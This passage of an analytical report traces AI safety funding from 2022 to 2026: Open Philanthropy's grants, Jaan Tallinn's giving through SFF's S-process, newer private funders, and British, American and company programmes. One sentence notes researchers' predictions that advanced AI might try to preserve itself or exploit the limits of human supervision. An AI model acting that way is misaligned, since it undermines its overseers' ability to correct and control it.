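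Open Philanthropy's later figures show that the projection was too low. If $25 million of the $50 million for technical research in 2024 went to benchmarks, the remaining $25 million went to other work, more than twice the projection. The true figure for other work could be lower because the analysis covered evaluations of all kinds, whereas Berger's $25 million was only for benchmarks of language-model agents. If evaluations kept their 68% share of the final total, $16 million was left for other technical work. A reasonable range is therefore $16 million to $25 million, or 60% to 74% less than in 2022.

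The projection assumed that grants would appear in the database at a steady rate and that the mix of projects would stay the same. Both assumptions were doubtful. Grants are usually published after a delay, so many made in the summer would have been missing in October. Open Philanthropy had also invited proposals for agent benchmarks in 2023, and the resulting grants may have been concentrated in early 2024. Between the October count and the final figures, money for benchmarks and evaluations rose from $19 million to $25 million, while money for other technical work rose from $9 million to $25 million. If the categories match, nearly three-quarters of the money that the October count missed went to other technical work, which had seemed to be disappearing.

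Publication delays cannot explain the fall between 2022 and 2023, because even the last grants of 2023 were more than nine months old by October 2024. McAleese's count shows a similar fall, from $73 million to $46 million. But subtracting one count from the other does not show what Open Philanthropy spent on AI policy. For 2023, that would leave just $3 million for policy, evaluations and everything else, which is too little for a funder with a whole team working on AI governance, so the two counts must have classified some grants differently.

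It makes sense to include evaluations in a measure of total funding. Berger says that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks to check whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with creating a pandemic. The case for excluding them is that a benchmark only measures what a system can do, and the October analysis raised the concern that few grants went directly towards making AI systems safe. Either way, Open Philanthropy's support for technical research had not returned to its 2022 level by the end of 2024. With evaluations included, it was $50 million in 2024, compared with at least $62 million in 2022. Large multi-year grants may have made the 2022 figure unusually high, but the growth in Open Philanthropy's AI work after the collapse must have come from elsewhere, most likely fieldbuilding.

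### Why Open Philanthropy was slow

In March 2025, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent too slowly on technical research and that "we're now playing catchup". The main reasons he gave were that it had struggled to hire qualified senior people and had been disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants.

The hiring problem was severe because so few people handled these grants. Ajeya Cotra managed the technical portfolio until 2024, when she chose to focus on tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possibility that AI would transform society within a few years. Open Philanthropy searched externally for a senior replacement with extensive technical AI safety experience but did not find one. Peter Favaloro, who already worked there, took over late in the year. One critic estimated that perhaps one person had been working full-time on technical grants until then.

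Favaloro agreed that a shortage of grantmakers, caused partly by difficulty in hiring, had held back technical funding over the previous year or two. But when Open Philanthropy tried to find out what it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. The staff shortage is therefore a less complete explanation, because extra grantmakers cannot immediately fund projects that do not exist, though they can encourage researchers to start them.

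The disappointment with earlier grants reflected a judgement about their value and had little to do with staff numbers. Berger thinks Open Philanthropy was too slow to see how progress in AI was changing the value of technical work. Researchers had long predicted that advanced systems might try to preserve themselves or exploit the limits of human supervision. By 2024, models were capable enough for researchers to begin testing such predictions and trying countermeasures. A funder that judged technical research by its results from a few years earlier would have missed this change.

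A staff shortage is also likely to affect small applicants more than large ones, because a $100,000 grant can take nearly as much work to assess as a $1 million one. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (2024) said Open Philanthropy was short of capacity and likely to miss new organisations that needed less than $250,000, individuals seeking grants, and urgent requests. The Future Fund's regrantors had been good at finding these kinds of applicants.

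A lack of money does not seem to have limited Open Philanthropy's AI spending by 2024. Total giving was about the same as in 2022, but support for GiveWell's charities had dropped from $350 million to $87 million, which left more for other causes. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that total giving rose by more than 50% to over $1 billion in 2025, which implies about $670 million in 2024. The $168 million for technical work, security and fieldbuilding was roughly a quarter of that.

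### The rise in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy grew from just over 100 staff to nearly 150 during 2024. The next year, Favaloro's new team invited proposals for technical research and planned to give out at least $40 million within a few months, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy had committed to such research in all of 2024. Commitments across technical work, security and fieldbuilding more than doubled in 2025, to $351 million. Including biosecurity, the total rose from $198 million to $416 million. Open Philanthropy thus met its aim of roughly doubling its spending on catastrophic risks within two years of announcing it.

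An outside count gives a similar result. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) found that Coefficient Giving's published grants for 2025 numbered 226 and were worth about $400 million. That total is higher than Coefficient Giving's own figure, probably because the bulletin includes everything in two of the funder's funds, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks in general.

Open Philanthropy increased its spending mainly by making more grants rather than larger ones, which supports the view that staff had been the limit. The 226 grants averaged about $1.8 million, close to the $1.67 million average that McAleese found for AI safety grants up to 2023. McAleese's total for that period, $336 million, implies about 200 grants. Even allowing for the wider scope of the 2025 count, Open Philanthropy was now making about as many grants in one year as it had in all the years up to 2023.

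In 2026, Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion for the year. It committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. Most of its catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million dated from that year, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. It had also shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needed approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and a $10 million grant for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation.

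Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, still described staff time as its main constraint. It had more staff than in 2023, more promising projects and a stronger belief that transformative AI might arrive soon, so it might not have been able to spend $1 billion well in 2023. But how much money each person could handle clearly depended on the organisation's own rules. It was short of staff in 2023 and 2024 partly because it had hired too few people and partly because it required a lot of work from them before approving a grant.

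## Jaan Tallinn's giving and the new private donors

Open Philanthropy's published AI safety grants fell in 2023, and Jaan Tallinn, who had already been giving for years, did more than any other private donor to fill the gap. His donations to all causes rose from $23 million in 2022 to $44 million in 2023 and $51 million in 2024. Several newer private funders opened or grew in 2023 and 2024, but their known AI safety grants were small until 2025.

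### Tallinn's pledge

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn committed to giving away, each year from 2020 to 2024, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the cryptocurrency of the Ethereum network. Ether's lowest price in 2022 was $993.64, so Tallinn put that year's minimum at $19.9 million in *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview*.

| Year | Lowest ether price | Minimum | Amount given, all causes |
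|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4M | $22M |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9M | $23M |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8M | $44M |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42.0M | $51M |

The pledge explains little of the jump in 2023, when the minimum rose by $4 million and Tallinn's giving rose by $21 million. In 2024 the minimum rose by 76% and his giving by only 16%, so the pledge came much closer to determining how much he gave. With the pledge, a second large AI safety donor had tied his giving to cryptocurrency, but Tallinn's promise was easier to keep than Sam Bankman-Fried's because the minimum fell whenever the price did.

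Tallinn expected to need more ways of giving even before FTX collapsed, though the timing of the increase is also consistent with a response to the collapse. In April 2022, he wrote in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* that if ether held its price, SFF's main grant process could not handle the resulting amount alone. Much of the growth over the next two years came through new channels.

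Tallinn's pledge ended in 2024, but he continued to give. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2025) reported more than $4 million in grants in the first quarter of 2025 and promised at least $10 million for that year's SFF round.

### How SFF divides the money

SFF distributes most of Tallinn's money through its S-process, short for "simulation process". It used six evaluators, called recommenders, in the second round of 2023 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023) and twelve in 2024. For each applicant, a recommender specifies a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do once the applicant has received a given amount. The curve normally slopes downwards, since a group's first $100,000 may keep it open while its fifth $100,000 pays for something less important.

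An algorithm then takes the recommenders in turn, each time giving some money to the applicant that recommender's curves rank highest at that point. In a simplified example, two recommenders each have $200,000 to hand out in steps of $100,000. The three applicants are A, B and C, and B and C need only $100,000 each. The recommenders score all three as follows.

| | A, first $100,000 | A, second $100,000 | B | C |
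|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Recommender 2 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

Recommender 1 goes first and gives $100,000 to A. Recommender 2 also likes A, but values a second $100,000 for it at only 3, and so funds C instead. Recommender 1 then funds B rather than giving A more, and Recommender 2 gives the last $100,000 to A. A ends up with $200,000, and B and C get $100,000 each, even though only one recommender saw any value in each of them.

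The recommenders look at these provisional results, vote on which applications to discuss, and revise their curves until the last meeting. Meanwhile, the donor sets similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how far to defer to each one. The donor can also adjust the final amounts. Recommenders cannot fund applicants with whom they have a conflict of interest.

SFF designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. In 2024, the Charter Cities Institute received $119,000 even though more than one recommender publicly disowned the grant. That year SFF also split its recommenders into a main track and two smaller ones, "fairness" and "freedom". It added a simulated recommender whose curves were the average of everyone else's, which gave some weight to broad agreement. The main track accounted for $11.78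 million of the $19.01 million, and the simulated recommender for $1.69 million.

Speculation grants are made before a funding round ends. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) deducts them from the amount later recommended, but an applicant whose grant exceeds the recommendation keeps the full grant. According to SFF, a laboratory at the Australian National University received $480,000 through a speculation grant in 2024, when the recommenders would have given it $32,000. Tallinn can also bypass the process. He gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at MIT in 2023, and the recommenders later judged that $223,000 would have been the right amount.

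### Lightspeed Grants

Lightcone Infrastructure set up Lightspeed Grants in 2022 and planned to distribute about $5 million in its first round. Tallinn was the main donor. The round ran alongside SFF's in the second half of 2023, with different recommenders but many of the same applicants. Lightspeed decided its grant amounts first, and SFF's recommenders took them into account so that an organisation applying to both would not get too much.

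Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million, nearly twice what it had planned and slightly more than SFF's own $9.16 million. The amounts by which speculation grants and Tallinn's gift to MIT exceeded the recommendations added another $2.51 million, for a combined total of $21.29 million.

Many of Lightspeed's grants went to individuals and very small projects. One person received $10,600 to learn alignment research, and another received $244,500 for AI safety research. Applicants like these had depended on the Future Fund's regrantors, and Open Philanthropy had little staff time to consider them. SFF's grants were generally larger. McAleese calculated that its median AI safety grant was $100,000, four times the LTFF's.

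The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) keeps a single list of recommended grants from all its rounds, and the entries for the second half of 2023 add up to only about $11 million. The list leaves out most of the individuals who received Lightspeed's small grants, so a count of SFF's spending based on it would miss about $10 million.

### SFF's AI safety grants from 2022 to 2024

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
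|---|---|---|---|
| General application rounds, including Lightspeed | $18.2M | $41.4M | $19.9M |
| Round for AI chip safeguards | – | – | $4.1M |
| Initiative Committee | – | – | $16.6M |
| Total, all causes | $18.2M | $41.4M | $40.6M |
| AI safety | $7M–$11M | About $30M | $28M–$32M |

SFF does not label its grants by subject, so the AI figures require some judgement. For 2022, the lower figure counts only recipients that clearly worked on AI, such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center. The higher figure adds groups that worked on it only in part, such as Lightcone and the Topos Institute. The $30 million for 2023 is McAleese's estimate, which includes Lightspeed and looks about right. Sorting the recipients of that year's first round in the same way gives $13 million to $15 million for AI, so to reach $30 million the second round would have needed to supply $15 million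 to $17 million out of $21.3 million.

Tallinn's funding for AI safety roughly tripled in 2023. About half of the $23 million increase across all causes came from the first round, which grew from $8.7 million in 2022 to $20.1 million. The evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center received $3.2 million and FAR AI, a research nonprofit, received $3.1 million, together nearly a third of that round. Most of the rest of the increase came from Lightspeed. SFF's own recommendations in the second half of the year were slightly smaller than in the second half of 2022.

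McAleese's 2024 estimate covers only the one general round that SFF held that year, which was worth $19.9 million across all causes. The estimate is $13.2 million, which would be a fall of more than half. In 2024 SFF also started making grants through an Initiative Committee, which chooses projects itself and does not take applications, according to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The committee recommended $16.6 million in its first year.

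At least $10.2 million of the committee's money was for AI. The largest grant was $4 million to Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity. The Center for AI Safety and its political arm together received $2.3 million. Another $4.7 million went to organisations with a partial interest in AI, and $1.7 million to other organisations, including the foundation behind the messaging app Signal.

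SFF also ran a round for "flexible hardware-enabled governors", devices that would let AI chips enforce limits on their own use. Its grants totalled $4.1 million, of which Tallinn paid $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. Adding this round and the committee's AI grants to McAleese's $13.2 million gives $28 million to $32 million. The apparent fall in 2024 therefore comes almost entirely from omitting these two channels.

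Applicants still had less money available in the general rounds, which fell from $41.4 million in 2023 to $19.9 million in 2024, and there was no Lightspeed round for small projects in 2024. A group that did not work on chips and was unknown to the Initiative Committee was competing for less than half as much money as in 2023. Tallinn later described SFF's funds as "ridiculously contested" when explaining an experiment to help applicants raise money elsewhere.

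The experiment was probably the matching scheme that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced in 2025, in which Tallinn pays part of a grant only if other donors contribute. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) listed $34.3 million in recommended grants, of which $9.7 million depended on matching. SFF had expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million. In 2024 it had also given more than the top of its predicted range, which was $5 million to $15 million.

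### Founders Pledge and the Navigation Fund

Private giving outside Open Philanthropy grew quickly in 2024, but mostly for causes other than AI. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)* (Moore and Hoeijmakers, 2025) estimated how much money passed through more than 60 organisations that try to direct donations to where they do the most good. Excluding Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, the total rose from about $200 million in 2023 to $300 million in 2024. Most of the growth came from Founders Pledge and the Navigation Fund.

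Founders Pledge advises wealthy members who have promised to donate. It moved $25 million in 2022, $80 million in 2023 and $140 million in 2024, so it supplied about $60 million of the $100 million increase. These figures cover all causes but include only donations that Moore and Hoeijmakers regard as high-impact; Founders Pledge's total for 2024 was $222 million.

The memo doesn't estimate how much Founders Pledge moved to AI safety, but its other estimates suggest the amount was small. About 30% of the $300 million, or $90 million, went to reducing global catastrophic risks, which include AI, pandemics and nuclear war. SFF and Longview Philanthropy each moved more than $30 million, mostly for these risks. That leaves less than about $30 million for Founders Pledge, the Navigation Fund and everyone else combined. The percentages are best guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong for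 AI safety to explain much of Founders Pledge's growth.

Tallinn probably paid for some of Founders Pledge's AI grants. The *Founders Pledge Inc* page on Kindora, a website that collects data about funders, lists 2025 grants of $1,096,000 to the Center for AI Safety, $584,000 to MATS and $540,000 to the Safe AI Forum. SFF had recommended $1,146,000, $639,000 and $580,000 for the same three organisations in 2024. Subtracting their speculation grants of $50,000, $55,000 and $40,000 leaves the amounts Tallinn still owed, which match Kindora's figures exactly. If he did pay through Founders Pledge, adding its grants to SFF's would count this $2.2 million twice. The dates also suggest that some of SFF's 2024 money did not arrive until 2025.

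The Navigation Fund was still getting started in 2024. Moore and Hoeijmakers list it among the few grantmakers working on AI risks and pandemics, and put its total giving that year between $10 million and $30 million. They do not say how much went to AI. Even if half did, that would have been $5 million to $15 million.

### Manifund and the Tactical Opportunities Fund

Five new grantmaking bodies opened between the start of 2023 and October that year, including Lightspeed and Manifund's regranting programme, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*. Austin Chen, who had worked on the prediction website Manifold Markets, founded Manifund in 2023. It publishes every proposal, can complete grants within days, and lets regrantors choose projects independently.

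This was similar to the Future Fund's favourite method, but on a far smaller scale. McAleese put Manifund's AI safety grants for 2024 at $1.5 million, while the Future Fund's regrantors had given $11 million to AI in under four months. In 2025, Manifund made 234 grants totalling about $6 million, or roughly $26,000 each on average. It could therefore replace many of the small grants lost with the Future Fund, but only a small share of the money.

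JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, started the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023. It pools money from several donors for projects that cannot wait for a normal grant decision. The fund raised about $30 million in its first three years, or $10 million a year on average, but has not reported how much of this it had spent. If it raised and spent the money evenly, it would have been a much larger replacement for the Future Fund than Manifund. But new funds usually grow, so its grants in 2023 and 2024 were probably below that average.

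### Longview Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute

Two older organisations had access to much more money. Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018 to advise major donors. Longview recommends grants to them and also manages its own funds. Moore and Hoeijmakers give its total for 2024 as more than $30 million in one place and more than $50 million in another. A Longview employee later said that it directed over $60 million in 2025, more than double the year before, which fits better with the lower figure.

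Not all of this was for AI. At the end of 2025, Longview Philanthropy had six grantmakers for AI and four for nuclear weapons, and had helped start a $10 million nuclear programme. Longview's fund for the general public received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, a small part of the total. People giving more than $100,000 can use private funds, including one for advanced AI, whose reports go only to donors. Outside counts of published grants will miss much of this money.

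Longview's fastest growth came in 2026. A running total of grants on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. At that pace it would direct about $350 million in 2026, more than ten times the lower estimate for 2024.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on AI risk and also makes grants, had enough money to replace the Future Fund's AI grants for several years, but its own grants remained much smaller. It had received a cryptocurrency donation worth about $600 million on paper. One reader of McAleese's post projected that FLI would spend $30 million on AI safety in 2024, assuming it could turn half of the donation into cash and spend it over ten years. The reader doubted that FLI would spend so much, and McAleese later estimated $5 million, based on the grant programmes FLI had announced. FLI had also funded $1.5 million of SFF's grants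 in the second half of 2023.

### How much of the Future Fund they replaced

Within about a year, Tallinn replaced most of what the Future Fund had given to AI safety. SFF's AI grants, with Lightspeed, rose by between $19 million and $23 million from 2022 to 2023, which is 59% to 72% of the $32 million that the Future Fund committed in 2022. The increase is 27% to 51% of the $45 million to $70 million that the Future Fund might have given in a full year.

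The newer donors may have closed the rest of the first gap in 2024. SFF's AI grants that year were $17 million to $25 million above their 2022 level. Adding $1.5 million from Manifund and at most $10 million from the Tactical Opportunities Fund gives $29 million to $37 million, close to the Future Fund's $32 million. Longview and the Navigation Fund would add something, but the amount is uncertain without AI figures for both 2022 and 2024. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* records that Tallinn helped pay for a fund set up by AI companies, so company money and private money overlap slightly as well.

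| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund | $1.5M | $6M | $6M | Mainly AI safety |
| Tactical Opportunities Fund | Unknown | About $10M | Unknown | AI safety |
| Longview | About $30M | Over $60M | $350M | AI and other catastrophic risks |
| FLI | $5M | Unknown | Unknown | AI safety |
| Navigation Fund | $10M–$30M | Unknown | Unknown | All causes |
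| Founders Pledge | $140M | Unknown | Unknown | All causes |

Other private donors began giving on a large scale mainly after 2024. Besides Longview, they include Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, which gave about $30 million in 2025 and planned to give $100 million in 2026. Its interests include animal welfare as well as AI. Lightcone returned to grantmaking in 2026 with Lightcone Commons, which uses the S-process and planned four rounds a year. The program expected to distribute $20 million that year, twice what Lightspeed had recommended in 2023.

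The line between Open Philanthropy and other private funders also became less clear. SFF had forecast $20 million to $40 million for 2026, but its recommendations reached about $63 million, including $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor. Nearly two-thirds of SFF's growth since 2022 depended on Moskovitz, although SFF's recommenders gave applicants a second chance at funding. SFF also still funded work outside AI, and its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* invited proposals on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

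## Government and company money after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Within 13 months, governments and AI companies had announced four programmes for AI safety worth about $167 million, five times what the Future Fund had committed to the field. But about three-quarters of this was a British government fund that also had other purposes and took no applications. The other three were grant programmes, and private donors supplied part of their money.

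| Programme | Announced | Sum | Period | Who could apply | First money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 27 February 2023 | $20M | Budget years 2023 and 2024 | US universities and research nonprofits | Probably autumn 2023 |
| UK Foundation Model Taskforce, later the AI Safety Institute | 24 April 2023 | £100M | Not stated | Nobody: it hired staff and chose partners | Staff from mid-2023 |
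| Frontier Model Forum, AI Safety Fund | 25 October 2023 | Over $10M | No fixed end | Invited researchers, then open calls from late 2024 | From April 2024 |
| OpenAI, Superalignment Fast Grants | 14 December 2023 | $10M | One round | Academic labs, nonprofits, individuals, graduate students | During 2024 |
| UK AI Safety Institute, grants for outside researchers | May 2024 | Up to £8.5M | Not stated | Researchers, who could include foreign partners | Due February 2025 |

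### From ChatGPT to the AI Safety Institute

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023 and promised it £100 million on 24 April, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. Foundation models are the large, general-purpose AI systems behind products like ChatGPT. Safety was only one of the taskforce's aims at this stage. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure and public service procurement, to give Britain "sovereign" AI capability and help the economy grow. Trials in public services were expected to start within six months.

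The emphasis began to change in May, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprised them by asking about the risks, and persuaded each to let the government test new models before release. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce in June. At the time, the department that housed it employed one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI systems.

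On 7 September, the government renamed its AI taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce because of its new focus on the risks of frontier AI systems. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that after 11 weeks of hiring, its researchers had more than 50 years of combined relevant experience. Hogarth (2023) put the total at 150 years by the end of October.

In November, the taskforce became a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. The institute took over the taskforce's research and testing. Markson (2023) explained in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the technology department kept the rest of the taskforce's work, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capability. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*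 (2023). Britain had set up a permanent safety body less than a year after that release, and had promised the money before deciding to concentrate on safety.

### What the British money paid for

The UK government said in November 2023 that its £100 million made it the largest national funder of AI safety in the world. This figure probably overstates its safety spending, because in April the government had promised the same £100 million for infrastructure and procurement too. It did not publish a split between these purposes or say how many years the money would cover. It promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed that much, but did not state the yearly amount. One reader of McAleese's post guessed $20 million for 2024.

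Staff numbers give a rough check on that guess. In May 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024) had just over 30 technical researchers. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the maximum salary, except for senior leaders, at £145,000. If 30 researchers each earned that maximum and cost the institute twice their salary, the research team would have cost £8.7 million a year, or about $11 million. Other civil servants, work by partners and any unusually heavy computing use would add to this. A total of $20 million for 2024 is therefore plausible, though it could easily have been higher.

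The government also spent £27.7 million on the two-day AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. That is about $35 million, slightly more than the Future Fund committed to AI safety in 2022. The summit may have done a lot to persuade other governments to act, but it was a diplomatic event. Counting its cost as AI safety funding would make the recovery look much faster than it was for researchers.

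Outside researchers waited much longer for British grants. In May 2024, during an AI summit in Seoul, Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* reported the first programme, which would fund research on protecting society from the effects of AI. Proposals were due on 26 November, and the institute planned to award the money in February 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. On that schedule, the first grants would arrive nine months after the announcement and more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

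Some nonprofits may have received British government money earlier. In September 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce announced that it would work with outside organisations including ARC Evals (the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center), Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. But the taskforce chose these partners itself and published no record of paying them.

By May 2026, the institute had about 100 employees and £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing. The New York Times contrasted this with the roughly $10 million that the equivalent American body would receive that year. The comparison is uneven because the £360 million covers several years and the $10 million covers one. The institute had about $160 million a year, or 16 times the American amount, if the £360 million covered only its first three years, and less if some of the money was for later years.

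### American and other public money

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research, opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme three months after ChatGPT's release. The post *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research* says that the announcement followed a year of negotiation, so the talks must have begun around early 2022, when the Future Fund was also starting. ChatGPT therefore cannot have been the original reason for the programme, and the money would probably have arrived without ChatGPT or the FTX collapse.

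NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) set out two sizes of grant. At each of two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, NSF would make up to five awards of at most $800,000, for up to three years, and up to four awards of at most $1.5 million, for up to four years. Nine awards at the maximum would cost

5 × $0.8M + 4 × $1.5M = $10M,

which was the budget for each year. NSF planned to pay for the first round from its 2023 budget. The American government's 2023 financial year ended that September, so the first money probably reached universities in the autumn.

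In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 university-led projects. It had excluded research on defending AI systems against attackers. Only two of the project descriptions, from Harvard and from a team at UCLA and the University of Illinois, were mainly about systems that generate text or other content. Most of the others concerned robots, self-driving cars, power grids or general methods for making machine learning reliable. Some of this work may help control more advanced AI, but anyone counting only research aimed at severe risks would leave out much of the $10.9 million. Spread over three or four years, the awards come to only $2.7 million to $3.6 million a year.

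Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the programme's $20 million by recommending a grant to NSF to pass on to researchers. Adding the full $20 million to Open Philanthropy's own grants would count that $5 million twice. The other $15 million was new public money, or three dollars for each dollar from Open Philanthropy. This was good value if NSF would not otherwise have funded the work, and Open Philanthropy's support was described as "essential" in the post announcing the programme.

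America founded an AI Safety Institute at about the same time as Britain, but TIME put the British institute's budget at around ten times the American one's. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test their models before release. The institute continued after the change of government in 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Other countries, including Canada, Japan, France and Singapore, set up similar institutes. These institutes mainly add government staff and do not replace grants.

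The total depends heavily on which older programmes count as AI safety funding. In 2022, UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, announced £117 million for centres to train at least 500 doctoral students in AI. Responsible and trustworthy AI was one of its priorities, alongside health, farming, defence and several other subjects. Counting the whole sum would add about $150 million, more than all the American programmes and company grants combined, even though the students would mostly work on other subjects.

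### Grants from AI companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which announced a $10 million AI safety fund in 2023. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* presents the fund partly as a way to keep a voluntary commitment the four companies had made at the White House earlier that year, to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their models. The fund was therefore a response to political pressure, which had grown considerably since ChatGPT's release. The philanthropists who shared the cost were the Packard and McGovern foundations, Jaan Tallinn, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The Forum did not publish how much each donor gave.

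The fund was slow to distribute money. It began awarding its first grants in April 2024, six months after the launch, to researchers it had approached itself. The grants paid for testing what advanced models can do and what risks they pose. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund limited support to projects on versions of the most advanced general-purpose models that companies had already released. That would rule out a lot of theoretical work, and courses or fellowships for new researchers.

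The fund invited open proposals in late 2024 and received more than 100. In December 2025, over two years after the launch, the Frontier Model Forum announced that 11 of the applicants had received more than $5 million. They included four universities and several nonprofits, among them Apollo Research, FAR AI and SecureBio. A change of management may have caused part of the delay. The Meridian Institute, the independent organisation running the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. Even then, the fund had not spent all its money and, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, had completed only two rounds of grants.

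OpenAI's programme, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, was faster and more open. It offered between $100,000 and $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers, and $150,000 fellowships to graduate students. The grants were for research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and applicants did not need experience in alignment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the Future Fund's original four staff, helped set up the programme. In his post *Superalignment Fast Grants* on For Our Posterity, Aschenbrenner gave a deadline of 18 February 2024. OpenAI promised answers within four weeks, so applicants should have heard by mid-March, three months after the launch.

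Like the Future Fund, the programme moved quickly, but it was more competitive. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) gives an acceptance rate below 2%, compared with 4% in the Future Fund's open call. At an average of $200,000 each, $10 million would pay for 50 grants, which implies more than 2,500 applications at that acceptance rate. OpenAI had encouraged academics new to the subject to apply, and they may have made up many of the applicants, so the low rate does not show how former Future Fund grantees fared.

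According to a comment on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, at least half of the $10 million came from Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. OpenAI's announcement confirms that Schmidt was a partner but does not say how the money was split.

### Safety spending inside the companies

AI companies spend more on their own safety teams than on outside grants, but they do not publish the amounts. McAleese estimated the cost by asking what each team would need if it were an independent nonprofit:

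annual cost = safety staff × average salary × 2.

The doubling covers everything besides salaries. Taxes and benefits typically add about 30% to the cost of an employee, and offices, travel and computing power add more. McAleese based the doubling on the tax returns of two AI safety nonprofits. Total spending was 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research.

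This gave a combined total of $32 million a year for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a smaller company called Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. If the average salary was $200,000, each researcher would cost $400,000, so $32 million would pay for 80 researchers, with a range of about 48 to 135.

The estimate is probably low. McAleese thinks so too, because companies are likely to spend much more on computing power than nonprofits do. Using Redwood's multiplier of 3.3 instead of 2 would raise the total to $53 million. The estimate probably understates pay as well. The New York Times reported that many employees of the British institute had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. If the 80 researchers in the example earned $500,000 each, the formula would give $80 million. The true multiplier would probably be lower at that level, since offices and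 travel do not cost more when salaries rise, but pay alone would come to $40 million, more than the original total of $32 million. The estimate also leaves out other large developers, such as Meta and Microsoft.

It is harder to decide how much of this work to count as AI safety. McAleese mentions OpenAI's role in inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. The method makes models less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes them more useful and easier to sell. One reader of the post argued that companies pay for some safety research for this reason. The full cost of the teams is probably higher than $32 million, but counting only the work a company would not have done for commercial reasons could bring the total well below that.

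The more serious problem for dating the recovery is that McAleese gives only one yearly figure, not separate estimates for 2022 and 2024. The companies already had safety teams before FTX collapsed. If they spent $32 million in both years, including them would raise both totals equally and would not replace any of the lost money. Only growth in their spending could replace it, and McAleese's estimate does not measure growth.

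### Whether this money counts as recovery

Government and company money increased the field's resources and paid for some things that grants could not. By January 2025, the British institute had tested 16 models, including at least three leading ones before their public release. An independent nonprofit might have had the skills to do this, but it would have needed the companies' permission. The institute also gave researchers stable jobs. Its early recruits included people from Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. A researcher who moves from a one-year stipend to a government salary no longer needs a grant, which leaves more grant money for others.

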